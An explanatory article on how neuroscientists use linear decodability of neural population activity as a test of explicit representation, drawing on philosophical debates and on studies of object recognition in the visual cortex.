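# Linear decodability as a criterion for explicit representation in neuroscience

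## What is a linear readout of neural activity?

A fact about the world, such as whether a monkey is looking at a cat or a dog, is linearly decodable from a group of neurons if a weighted sum of their activity predicts that fact better than guessing would. Many neuroscientists treat linear decodability as the criterion for explicit information, which is roughly information that the next neurons along could use directly. They call information implicit when it is present but takes more computation to extract. Critics object that a scientist may be able to decode information from a brain area even if the brain never uses that information.

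### From spikes to points in a space

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. An electrode close to a neuron can detect its individual spikes, and the simplest way to summarise them is the firing rate, the number of spikes divided by the time over which they were counted. Rates are often low. In *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) analysed a recording of 164 neurons from monkey motor cortex, a region that helps to control movement, in which the mean rate was 6.7 spikes per second. They counted spikes in windows of 50 milliseconds, so the average neuron produced about a third of a spike per window. One neuron provides little evidence in such a short window, which is a good reason to look at many neurons together.

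The population response is a vector r = (r1, r2, ..., rn) that lists the firing rates of all the recorded neurons in a fixed order. Response space has one axis per neuron, so each population response is a single point in it. For example, three neurons firing at 5, 0 and 12 spikes per second correspond to the point (5, 0, 12) in three-dimensional space. The algebra is the same for 164 neurons, although the space can't be drawn. If the stimulus changes smoothly, as when a bar on a screen slowly rotates, the point traces out a curve, as Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) describe in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. Because neurons are noisy, showing the same picture twenty times produces twenty slightly different responses, so each stimulus has a cloud of points. Two stimuli are easy to tell apart when their clouds are far apart relative to their spread.

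Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) yields lists of the same kind from people lying in a scanner. It measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, rather than spikes themselves. It does this in small blocks of tissue called voxels, so r has one number per voxel. *Representational models*, a methods paper on analyzing such data, reports that electrode arrays and calcium imaging (which films cells that glow when active) can record hundreds of neurons in parallel, while fMRI can measure hundreds of thousands of voxels across the whole human brain. However, each voxel's value is something like an average over a great many cells and over time.

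### The weighted sum

A linear readout multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

w·r + b = w1r1 + w2r2 + ... + wnrn + b

The readout is "yes" if the total, w·r + b, is above zero and "no" otherwise. Suppose two neurons have weights 0.5 and −1, b is −1, "yes" means "cat", and "no" means "dog". When the neurons fire at 10 and 3 spikes per second, the total is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, so the readout is "cat". At 6 and 4 spikes per second, the total is 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, so the readout is "dog". The constant b sets a threshold, because w·r + b is above zero exactly when w·r is above −b. Without the comparison to zero, the same total can estimate a continuous quantity, such as the speed of a moving hand.

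The weights define a direction in response space, and the weighted sum measures how far along that direction a point lies. The points where the total is zero form a line if there are two neurons, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane (the higher-dimensional equivalent) if there are more. This boundary separates the responses that get a yes from those that get a no. Two classes of response are linearly separable if some flat boundary of this kind has all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other.

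A linear readout is appealing partly because it resembles a neuron, which also combines many inputs of different strengths and fires when the combined input is large enough. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, a study of how an area late in the monkey visual pathway responds to written words, compares the weights to the strengths of synapses and the boundary to the spiking threshold of downstream neurons.

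A large weight in a linear readout does not necessarily mean that the neuron carries information about the stimulus by itself. Suppose that neuron 1 fires more for cats than for dogs, but its rate also drifts, and that neuron 2 has the same drift but does not respond to either animal. Subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's cancels the drift, so a good readout gives neuron 2 a large negative weight even though its activity alone does not indicate which animal is present. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, work through this case with two voxels and warn against treating a map of weights as a map of where the information is.

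A linear readout of this sort is the most common example of a decoding model, which takes brain activity as input and predicts the stimulus, a task variable, or the subject's choice. When it succeeds, the activity must contain the relevant information in a form that this kind of decoder can use. An encoding model instead predicts the activity of each neuron or voxel from features of the stimulus or task. Researchers judge it by how well it predicts responses that were not used to fit it.

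### Fitting on some trials, testing on others

To find the weights, researchers collect many trials with known labels and fit the weights to give few wrong answers. The perceptron rule, which dates from the 1950s, is a simple way to do this. *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* presents a version that goes through the trials one at a time and changes nothing after a right answer. When the readout wrongly answers yes, the rule lowers the weights of the inputs that were active and raises the threshold. When the readout wrongly answers no, the rule does the reverse. If any set of weights classifies every trial correctly, the rule will find one. Laboratories now tend to use logistic regression or support vector machines, which choose the weights differently but can produce the same kind of weighted sum.

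High accuracy on the trials used for fitting means very little. With n neurons, a flat boundary can split n + 1 points into two groups in every possible way, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. If someone recorded 164 neurons on 165 trials and labeled the trials by tossing a coin, some set of weights would still, in general, reproduce every label. That readout would be overfitted, meaning that its weights reflect chance features of those particular trials.

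To guard against overfitting, researchers test the readout on trials that were not used to fit it. Cross-validation does this while still using every trial for both fitting and testing. In the ten-fold version, researchers divide the data into ten parts, fit the weights on nine, score the readout on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. They report the average of the ten scores. Glaser and colleagues point out that a researcher who tries many decoders and publishes whichever did best on the test trials has overfitted to those trials too.

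A readout's score is compared with chance, the score it could get without using the neural activity. With two equally common labels, chance is 50%, because guessing is right half the time. If three quarters of the trials show cats, a readout that always answers "cat" scores 75%. On 100 independent test trials with a chance level of 50%, guessing gets 55 or more right about 18% of the time and 60 or more right about 3% of the time. "Above chance" therefore means that the score is higher than luck could plausibly produce. A common check is to shuffle the labels among the trials, fit and test the readout again, and repeat this hundreds of times to see how often it scores as well with shuffled labels as with the real ones.

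The conclusions researchers can draw also depend on which data they hold out for testing. Suppose they fit a readout to responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog. If it works on new presentations of the same two photographs, they can conclude that the photographs evoke different responses, which is already true in the retina. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that a claim about cats and dogs in general requires a test on photographs of other cats and dogs. This test is still necessary when the readout is fitted to more photographs, because a readout with one weight per neuron can overfit even a large set.

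### A label that two neurons cannot give up

A linear readout cannot extract some kinds of information, even with unlimited data and no noise. For example, suppose two neurons each have an activity of 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is active. This function is called exclusive-or, or XOR. The activity of the two neurons fully determines the label, but no choice of weights and threshold gets all four cases right.

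Write θ for the threshold, so that the readout answers yes when w1r1 + w2r2 is greater than θ. Four conditions must then hold:

- Neither neuron fires and the answer must be no, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Only the first fires and the answer must be yes, so w1 > θ.
- Only the second fires and the answer must be yes, so w2 > θ.
- Both fire and the answer must be no, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w1 + w2 is greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. When plotted, the four responses are the corners of a square. The two "yes" corners are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the two "no" corners.

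Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, used the same example to show what an intermediate stage of processing can do. Add a third neuron that fires only when the other two both fire, so that r3 = r1 × r2. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 0.5 (that is, b = −0.5) now get every case right:

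| r1 | r2 | r3 | r1 + r2 − 2r3 − 0.5 | Answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | no | no |

With the third neuron added, one corner of the square sits off the page, so a tilted plane can separate the yes points from the no points. A plane can split these four points in all 16 possible ways, while a line on the page can split them in only 14.

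The multiplication is essential. A third neuron that fired at 2r1 + 3r2 would not help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum of r1 and r2. A processing stage that only computes weighted sums of its inputs therefore cannot make new information linearly decodable, though it can lose information that was.

A linear readout can score above chance even when two classes are not linearly separable. In the two-neuron case, a readout with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5 is wrong only when both neurons fire. If the four cases are equally common, it scores 75%, well above chance, although no linear readout can get all four right. Fitting by least squares instead sets both weights to zero, so the readout performs at chance. With real recordings, it is hard to tell whether errors mean that the classes are not linearly separable, since they might also come from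 noise and from the many neurons that the electrodes missed.

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), two macaques saw a colour and then a shape. Reward followed blue with a square and green with a diamond, but not the other two pairings. This is XOR again, because reward comes when exactly one of "blue" and "diamond" is true. In the first stage of training, linear readouts from 376 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, recovered the colour, the shape and the XOR rule. By the last stage, the readouts of colour and shape had become less accurate, while the readout of the rule had not changed detectably. A linear readout could not recover the rule from cells that respond to colour alone or to shape alone. It needs cells that respond to particular combinations of the two, as r3 does.

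### Amount and format

The third neuron in the table adds no information, since anyone who knows r1 and r2 can work out r3. We can check this using mutual information, which is the average drop in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. If the four cases are equally common, both labels are equally likely, so learning the label gives one bit of information. Either of the first two neurons alone gives zero bits about the label, because both labels remain equally likely. The pair gives the full bit, and so do all three neurons together. The third neuron changes the format of the information, meaning how the activity is arranged and hence which operations a reader needs to extract it.

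No operation on a signal can increase the information that the signal carries about something else, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Processing can still make that information easier to use, as *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates with an encrypted message. The plain text and the encrypted text carry the same mutual information about the message's topic, but a person can name the topic only from the plain text. Decryption therefore raises the usable information, which the paper defines relative to the set of functions that a given reader can compute.

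The inequality implies that no visual area of the brain can hold more information about the present image than the retinas do, because everything these areas receive about it comes through the eyes. Glaser and colleagues note that a powerful enough decoder could classify images from retinal recordings, but that this would not make classifying images the retina's purpose. The inequality is harder to apply to two areas within the brain, because it applies only if the later area gets its information entirely through the earlier one, and cortical areas have many connections that skip a stage.

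Whether a format is good depends on the decoder. A decoder that can multiply r1 by r2 could recover the XOR label from those two neurons without the third. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the word "representation", finds that whenever neuroscientists call a format usable, they are assuming something about what the decoder can do.

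## When is information explicit, and when only implicit?

The idea that some formats make information easier to use is older than neural decoding. In the 1980s, cognitive scientists and philosophers argued about it using examples from arithmetic and chess programs. Some thought information is explicit when a system contains a symbol for it, while others thought explicitness depends on how much work it takes to extract the information. Neuroscientists later adopted the second criterion and found a way to test for it in neural recordings.

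### Numerals and symbols

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the vision scientist David Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. In his example, the Arabic numeral 37 makes explicit that the number thirty-seven is three tens and seven ones, while the binary numeral 100101 shows it as a sum of powers of two, 32 + 4 + 1.

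The decimal numeral 1000 and the binary numeral 1111101000 stand for the same number, so neither carries more information than the other. But anyone can see from the decimal form that the number is a power of ten, while seeing this from the binary form takes some work. Binary makes it easier to see that 1024 is a power of two, because it is written as a 1 followed by ten zeros. Marr concluded that every representation makes some information explicit while pushing other information into the background, where it may be hard to recover. He did not say how hard it must be to recover information before it counts as implicit.

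The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a stricter view. According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), Fodor held that information is explicit only if a symbol in the system encodes it through the symbol's own form, much as the shape of a written word determines which word it is. This view suits a computer that stores one item in each memory location better than it suits the brain, where the same neurons can take part in representing many things at once. A neuron's firing rate may depend on both which animal is in view and where it is, so no separate part of the population response stands for "cat". Steiner argues that we should not equate explicit representation with any one storage scheme.

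### Information that a system has without a symbol for it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped to predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program stated such a rule. Dennett later distinguished three kinds of representation. Information is explicit if the system contains a symbol for it, implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit, and tacit if it is built into the way the system works, as the rules of addition are built into a pocket calculator.

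Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, took up the chess program and described several ways for a system to have information without any symbol for it:

- **In the order of steps.** A program that diagnoses faulty circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it is checking the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if its memory holds no record of this.
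- **In the surroundings.** Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy" carry the location of a house, but only in combination with the actual streets. Nobody could work out the location from the directions alone.
- **In rules that the system executes.** A program may contain the instruction to bring out the queen early. It then acts on the rule, but it can't reason about the rule or check it against evidence, because the rule is not among the things it represents.

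The weights of a linear readout are an example of a rule that a system executes. If a neuron's synaptic weights separate cats from dogs, they contain a lot of information about how the two animals differ. But other neurons receive only that neuron's output, so they have no direct access to the weights. When neuroscientists call information explicit, they usually mean explicit in the neurons' activity, not in the connections that produce that activity or read it out.

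### Counting the work

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh described computation as a process that makes implicit information explicit. The cube root of 125 is 5, for example, but the expression "∛125" is not explicitly about 5 until someone works it out.

One way to measure explicitness is by how much computation a particular creature must do to extract the information. The numeral "5" requires almost none. "The fifth root of 3125" requires some, and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" requires much more, although all three expressions refer to the same number. The amount also depends on the reader. Someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall the seventeenth root, so the expression is more explicit for that person than for other readers.

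Kirsh also proposed a sharper test, requiring that a system be able to access the information in constant time, meaning a time that doesn't grow with the size of the input. Robert Hadley replied in 1995 that this test would exclude nearly every sentence of a natural language, presumably because longer sentences take longer to understand. This is a serious problem, because a printed sentence is about as clear a case of explicit information as there is. Hadley also denied that the ordinary distinction between explicit and implicit was as confused as Kirsh had claimed. He thought it was still good enough for the question that had started the argument, whether human minds hold their beliefs and rules explicitly.

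Monge Martínez (1998), in *Explicitness with psychological ground*, looked for a position between the two camps, keeping a requirement about the structure of the representation but treating explicitness as a continuous dimension. This seems right to the extent that information can be more or less difficult to extract. But anyone who wants to sort information into "explicit" and "implicit" then has to choose a cutoff.

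### Knowledge that a person can report

Psychologists use "explicit" and "implicit" differently. They call knowledge explicit if a person can bring it to mind and report it, and implicit if it affects what the person does but the person can't report it. In artificial grammar experiments, for instance, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules. They can then judge whether new strings follow the rules with better than chance accuracy, even though they often can't say what the rules are.

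Psychologists' criteria for explicit knowledge include conscious access, verbal report and voluntary control. As Steiner points out, none of these determines whether a brain represents some content explicitly. The visual system processes a great deal of information that never becomes conscious. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can guess better than chance whether a stimulus is present while insisting that they see nothing, a condition called blindsight. If a linear readout could detect the stimulus from activity elsewhere in such a patient's brain, the information would be explicit in the neuroscientist's sense, even though psychologists would call the patient's knowledge of the stimulus implicit.

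### How neuroscientists came to mean a weighted sum

Francis Crick and Christof Koch applied the question to neurons in the 1990s, while looking for the brain activity that underlies visual awareness. Roughly, they called a feature's representation explicit if a group of neurons responds to the feature itself, so that detecting it takes no further complex processing. By this definition, the retina represents a face only implicitly. Its output contains the information that a face is present, but no retinal cells respond specifically to faces, whereas some cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex do.

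Crick and Koch's definition still requires neurons that stand for the feature, which keeps it fairly close to the idea of a symbol. In a 2007 paper on object recognition, James DiCarlo and David Cox instead asked what a simple decoder could extract from the whole population. They treated recognition as a problem of changing the format of visual information, a process they called untangling (described in the next section), and used linear classifiers to judge how explicit the information was at each stage. Information can be explicit under one approach and not the other. If a thousand neurons each respond very slightly more to cats than to dogs, no small group can reliably detect cats, but a weighted sum of all thousand may.

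In a 2010 comparison of several types of decoder on fMRI data, Masaya Misaki and colleagues gave the usual justification for the linear criterion, which is that downstream neurons could read out linearly decodable information "in a single step". Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a co-author, kept this sense of "explicit" in later work with Rogier Kievit (2013) and Jörn Diedrichsen (2019). *Use and usability*, which Kriegeskorte also co-wrote, reports that neuroscientists often use the word for information that a reader can access in one neurally plausible stage of processing.

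"One stage" is not the same as "a weighted sum", however. To get from one to the other, we need some assumptions:

- The reader is a neuron that receives direct input from the population, rather than the whole of the rest of the brain.
- In one stage, this neuron does no more than compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold.
- The neuron receives input from enough of the recorded neurons, and its synapses could have the weights that the decoder found.
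- The recording is a reasonable stand-in for the signals that the neuron receives.

The linear test can be too strict or too lenient, depending on which of these assumptions fails. Single neurons can carry out some nonlinear operations (discussed in a later section). If the reading neuron can do this, it may be able to use information that every linear readout misses, so the test is too strict. A neuron also typically receives input from only a small fraction of the neurons in another area, while the decoder can use all the recorded activity. In that case the test is too lenient, because the decoder can use weights that the reading neuron couldn't have. With fMRI the last assumption is also doubtful, since neurons don't receive voxels as input.

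Laboratories also have a practical reason to prefer linear decoders, since complicated ones can require a prohibitive amount of data. A researcher may therefore report a linear result without believing any of the four assumptions. The result then describes the recorded activity, but it doesn't show that the information is one stage away from use.

### Information, usable information and used information

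The question of when information is explicit overlaps with the question of when neural activity represents something at all. *Use and usability* sorts answers to that second question into three levels, according to what a researcher requires of a representation.

At Level 1, the activity only has to carry information, meaning that it depends statistically on something in the world. By this very permissive standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and an image on the retina represents everything that anyone could infer from it.

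At Level 2, an agent must be able to use the information. The paper separates the requirement that information be useful, meaning that it bears on the agent's goals, from the requirement that it be in a usable format, meaning that a suitable reader could extract it. A rat searching a maze for food may have linearly decodable information about the texture of the walls, which is usable but doesn't help it find the food. The same information could become useful if the rat decided to climb out.

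At Level 3, the activity must influence other parts of the brain or the animal's behaviour. Researchers usually test this by changing the activity and seeing what happens. Suppose a person watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many neurons carry information about the motion of particular dots or clusters, but if only some of them affect the judgement, only those neurons represent direction at Level 3.

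Linear decodability is a standard Level 2 test. The choice of labels is a guess about which information matters to the animal, and the choice of a linear decoder is a guess about which formats the animal can use. If decoding fails, the information may be absent, in another format, or too brief or too local for the recording method to detect. If decoding succeeds, the result supports what the paper calls a "how possibly" explanation, an account of how the brain could produce the behaviour. To learn how the brain actually produces it, researchers need evidence about effects.

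The paper does not treat each level as including the one below it. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, part of the midbrain, controls how the frog catches prey, but they still disagree about what the activity there represents and in what format. So we can know that a brain uses a signal without knowing whether the relevant information is linearly decodable from it.

Unlike Level 1, Level 2 also allows for mistakes. People often see a face in an electrical outlet. If some neurons respond the same way to faces and outlets, at Level 1 they represent "a face or an outlet" and are never wrong. If we assume that the neurons' function is to help find other people, their response to the outlet is an error. An assumption about format also makes errors possible. A more powerful reader might separate faces from outlets perfectly, but if the brain's reader is linear, the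 cases a linear readout gets wrong are the brain's errors too.

### Object identity in the retina

The retina is the usual example of information that is present but not explicit. A toy retina shows why a linear readout has trouble extracting this information. Suppose four cells form a ring, each with an activity of 0 or 1. Object A activates two neighbouring cells, and object B activates two opposite cells. Depending on the object's position, A produces 1100, 0110, 0011 or 1001, and B produces 1010 or 0101. No response belongs to both objects, so the activity always determines which one is present.

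No linear readout can get every case right, though. Each cell's activity averages 0.5 over A's positions and 0.5 over B's. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so any choice of weights gives A and B the same average total. A readout that got every case right would give a total above zero for every A response and at or below zero for every B response, so its average totals for A and B would differ.

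In a real retina, objects also change in size, pose and lighting, which makes things worse. The main definitions give similar verdicts on it:

| Definition | What makes information explicit | Is object identity explicit in the human retina? |
|---|---|---|
| Marr | The representation describes it directly | No, the retinal image describes the light at each point |
| Fodor | A symbol encodes it through its own form | No, there is no symbol for "cat" |
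| Kirsh | The creature can extract it with little computation | Hardly, because recognition takes a lot of processing |
| Crick and Koch | Some neurons respond to the feature itself | No, retinal cells respond to simpler patterns of light |
| DiCarlo and Cox | A simple readout, such as a linear one, can extract it | No, if the readout must cope with changes in position, size, pose and lighting |

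Cummins's directions to the house are a good comparison for how the retina can have information about which object is present. A retinal response identifies the object only when combined with facts about what objects look like, and the retina doesn't contain those facts.

Information is not implicit merely because it is in the retina. Marr notes that the frog detects bugs with its retina, and that the rabbit's retina contains what is apparently a hawk detector. For the frog, then, "there is a bug" may be explicit at the first stage of vision.

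We could also take the constant-time test literally. If the visual system passes every image through the same fixed number of stages, identifying an object takes about as long for one image as for another. The test would then count object identity as explicit in the human retina, even if ten stages of processing remained. Hadley objected that constant time is too strict for sentences, but here it seems too lenient. Counting stages avoids this problem, which is a good reason for neuroscientists to require a single step.

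We could also require only a better-than-chance score instead of a perfect one. As with XOR, a linear readout can beat chance on the four-cell retina even though the classes are not linearly separable. Something similar could easily happen with real photographs if, for example, the cats tended to be brighter than the dogs.

Linear decodability is a matter of degree, so calling information simply "explicit" requires choosing a cutoff. But a linear decoder's accuracy doesn't measure how much more processing the information needs. An accuracy of 75% might come from a population whose responses are one processing stage away from being linearly separable, or many stages away. Kirsh's measure, the amount of computation left to do, is closer to what people usually mean by "implicit", but we can't infer it from a decoder's accuracy.

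Whether the retina represents objects in a usable format also depends on the decoder. *Use and usability* points out that the rest of a person's visual system is a decoder that can get object identity from that person's retina. We could therefore say that the retina's format is usable for its owner but not for an outside observer with less computing power. The paper adds that this argument comes close to Level 3, because it appeals to a decoder that actually exists.

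Using the same linear readout everywhere keeps comparisons between brain areas meaningful. Choosing a person's whole visual system as the reader would also be coherent, but everything the person can recognise by sight would then be explicit in their retinas, and the term "explicit" could no longer distinguish the retina from the inferior temporal cortex. However, a fixed linear readout may not resemble the neurons that actually receive each area's output, and these neurons could differ from one area to the next.

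## How do sensory areas make information linearly decodable?

In monkeys and people, object recognition depends on the ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Each area can change the format of information about the image, but can't add to that information. A weighted sum of IT activity can identify objects despite changes in their position and size, which a weighted sum of retinal activity can't do.

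### Object manifolds

As a face turns, its point in response space moves along a curve. If the face can also tilt up and down, the possible responses form a two-dimensional surface. Changes in position, size and lighting add more dimensions, and the full set of responses that the face can evoke is its object manifold. About a million cells carry the retina's output to the brain, so the manifold lies in a space with about a million axes (DiCarlo and Cox, *Untangling invariant object recognition*, 2007). The manifold has only a few dimensions, one for each way the view can change.

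Object manifolds in the retina are highly curved because each retinal cell responds to light in one small patch of the image. Suppose six cells lie in a row, and two objects activate them as follows:

| Object and position | Response |
|---|---|
| A, at the left | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| B, at the left | 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| A, one cell further right | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |

The first two responses differ in two cells, while the first and third differ in four, so in response space A is closer to B in the same place than to A one step to the right. Real objects also vary in orientation, size and lighting, and their manifolds wind around each other so closely that no flat boundary separates one object's responses from the other's. DiCarlo and Cox call such manifolds tangled and compare them to two sheets of paper crumpled into a ball.

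The sheets are crumpled together, but they usually don't cross, so each retinal response still belongs to only one object. They cross when two objects produce the same image, as can happen when something hides most of an object or when a long object points straight at the viewer. Reformatting can't separate the objects in those cases.

To illustrate the problem, DiCarlo and Cox generated images of two faces, 120 pixels on each side, with mild variation in pose, position, size and lighting. The two faces' manifolds were tangled in pixel space and in the responses of 500 simulated V1 neurons, but were separate in the responses of 500 simulated IT neurons. The IT result is only an illustration, because DiCarlo and Cox gave the simulated IT neurons the kind of tuning that experimenters had seen in monkeys. Nobody at the time knew how to compute such responses from real images.

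### Selectivity before tolerance

Untangling means transforming population responses so that a linear readout can separate the object manifolds. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) attributes untangling to two kinds of computation that the ventral stream repeats at each stage. One makes neurons more selective for particular combinations of features. The other makes them more tolerant, so that they keep responding to those features when the view changes.

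The four-cell retina from the previous section shows how the two work together. Object A activates two neighbouring cells in a ring, object B activates two opposite cells, and no linear readout can classify the object correctly at every position. We can add four neurons, one for each pair of neighbouring cells. The neuron for cells 1 and 2 fires at r1 + r2 − 1, or stays silent if that number is negative, so it is active only when both cells are.

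| Retinal response | Object | Neurons for pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–1 | Sum of the four neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | A | 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 0110 | A | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 0011 | A | 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 1001 | A | 0 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 1010 | B | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 0101 | B | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The pair neurons are selective for a combination. A neuron that adds up their activity is tolerant, because its response to A is the same at every position. A threshold of 0.5 on this sum now separates the two objects perfectly.

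The order matters because if the first stage had only added up the activity of the four retinal cells, the total would have been 2 for every response in the table, and no later stage could have recovered the object's identity.

V1 seems to contain a version of both steps. Its simple cells respond to an edge or stripe of a particular orientation in a particular place. Its complex cells respond to the same orientation over a range of places. In the standard explanation, which goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, each complex cell pools the output of several simple cells. Computer models have extended this scheme as far as IT. DiCarlo and Cox argue that no stage has to solve the whole problem. A V1 neuron receives input from only a small part of the image and can't respond to a whole object, but it can reduce the tangling a little within that part. V2 can do the same with V1's output,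 and so on through the later stages, with each stage taking about 20 milliseconds.

They also suggest how the brain might find suitable transformations. V1 has roughly a hundred times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, so its responses can spread out along more axes, as the third neuron allowed in the XOR example. Images that reach the eye within a fraction of a second of each other usually show the same object, so the visual system could also learn to treat them alike without anyone labelling them. DiCarlo and colleagues report evidence that the ventral stream uses timing in this way to build tolerance, but they still describe the algorithm that produces the IT responses as little understood.

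### How a firing threshold untangles orientation

One case of untangling depends on the firing threshold, which every neuron has. A neuron fires when its membrane potential (the voltage across its outer membrane) rises above this threshold, and is silent below it. In *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells*, Gáspár, Polack and colleagues (2019) simulated how the threshold affects information about orientation.

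The model had 500 simple cells that responded to gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark stripes. A linear decoder had to sort the gratings into ten classes by orientation, so chance accuracy was 10%. The gratings also varied in phase (where the stripes fell), a nuisance variable that should not affect the decoder's answer.

In the model, a cell's membrane potential averages −60 millivolts (mV). A full-contrast grating at the cell's preferred orientation moves the potential up or down by as much as 12 mV, depending on whether the light stripes fall where the cell prefers light. The maximum change is about 4.2 mV for a grating 20 degrees from the preferred orientation and almost zero at 90 degrees. The table shows one such cell at four equally spaced phases, without noise. The output is how far the potential exceeds a threshold of −57 mV.

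| Angle from preferred orientation | Potential at the four phases (mV) | Average potential | Output at the four phases | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −48, −60, −72, −60 | −60 | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 2.25 |
| 20° | −55.8, −60, −64.2, −60 | −60 | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 |
| 90° | −60, −60, −60, −60 | −60 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Before the threshold, each cell's average over phases is the same for every orientation, because each rise at one phase cancels an equal fall at the opposite phase. Any weighted sum of the cells therefore also has the same average for every orientation, as with the four-cell retina. Equal averages don't rule out a score above chance, as the XOR example showed. But least squares and logistic regression rely on differences between the class averages, so here they set the weights to zero and the decoder performs at chance.

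Gáspár and colleagues found that linear decoding of the membrane potentials was no better than chance when phase varied, but about 87% accurate when phase was fixed. The failure with varying phase was therefore not due to noise or too few cells.

The threshold removes the falls and keeps part of the rises, so they no longer cancel, and the cell's average output is now highest at its preferred orientation. A readout can do better still by adding up four cells that have the same preferred orientation and whose preferred phases are spaced like those in the table. Before the threshold, their potentials add up to −240 mV whatever the orientation and phase. After it, their outputs add up, at all four phases, to 9 for a grating at the preferred orientation, 1.2 for one 20 degrees off and 0 for one at right angles. The standard model of a complex cell has much the same form as this sum.

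The threshold also destroys information. Potentials of −60 and −72 mV both produce an output of 0, so later stages can't distinguish them. To measure the loss, the researchers used an optimal decoder, which is based on the exact process that generates the model's responses and so sets an upper limit on any decoder's accuracy. Its accuracy only fell as they raised the threshold. The linear decoder's accuracy rose to a peak at a threshold of about −57 mV and then fell, reaching chance again once the threshold was so high that no cell fired. The best threshold for a linear decoder is therefore a compromise between keeping information and making it linearly decodable.

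A threshold does not make orientation linearly decodable in every population. When the researchers repeated the simulation with cells like those of the retina, which respond to a spot of light rather than a stripe, orientation could not be linearly decoded at any threshold. The potential of a cell with a round receptive field varies by the same amount for gratings of every orientation, so its average output after thresholding is also the same. As with the ring, the cells must first be selective for a combination of inputs for a threshold to work.

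They also recorded the membrane potentials of four simple cells in awake mice. The thresholds were 1.8 to 3.8 mV above each cell's average potential, and all four were in the range where the model's linear decoder would reach at least 90% of its best accuracy. If V1 preserved as much total information as possible, the thresholds should be low, and only three of the four cells fitted that prediction. Four cells are too few to establish what V1 thresholds are for. The simulation more convincingly demonstrates that a very simple operation can lower the total information in a population while raising the amount that is linearly decodable.

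### Reading out objects from IT

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, tested whether object identity is linearly decodable in inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the other end of the ventral stream. Two monkeys looked at a fixed point while 77 greyscale pictures appeared for 93 milliseconds each. The pictures belonged to eight groups, including human faces, vehicles, foods and toys. At each of 364 sites in IT, an electrode recorded the combined spikes of the few neurons near its tip.

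The researchers counted spikes in four 50-millisecond windows, starting 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. They fitted one linear readout per group and took the group with the highest total as the answer. On trials that they had not used for fitting, the results were as follows:

| Task | Chance | 100 sites | 256 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the 8 groups? | 12.5% | 81% | 94% |
| Which of the 77 pictures? | 1.3% | 49% | 72% |

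Nonlinear decoders did not do much better than linear ones. The information was also available very early. A readout of 256 sites classified the picture into the right group 70% of the time using only the spikes from a single 12.5-millisecond window, about 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The average site produced 0.18 spikes in that window.

These scores alone don't show that IT has untangled anything, because the test trials used the same 77 pictures as the fitting trials. The paper's supplement also says that the pictures differed in overall brightness and contrast, and that a decoder could partly identify the group from such simple properties. The important test is whether a readout fitted to one set of views works on others.

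For this test the researchers recorded from 71 more sites and showed each picture in five versions: standard size and position, half size, double size, and shifted by 2 or 4 degrees of visual angle. They fitted the readout to one version and tested it on the others, and accuracy fell by less than 10%. They also fitted the readout to 70% of the pictures and used it to classify the rest, and it did only slightly worse than before. It did much worse when they replaced the eight groups with random sets of pictures, so the IT responses reflected something that the pictures in a group had in common.

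The monkeys had seen the standard pictures about 30,000 times each, so IT might have learned each object's various appearances separately. To check, Hung and colleagues compared responses to familiar objects with responses to new ones. At the 13 sites they could use for this, the responses were about equally tolerant to changes in position and size for both kinds of object.

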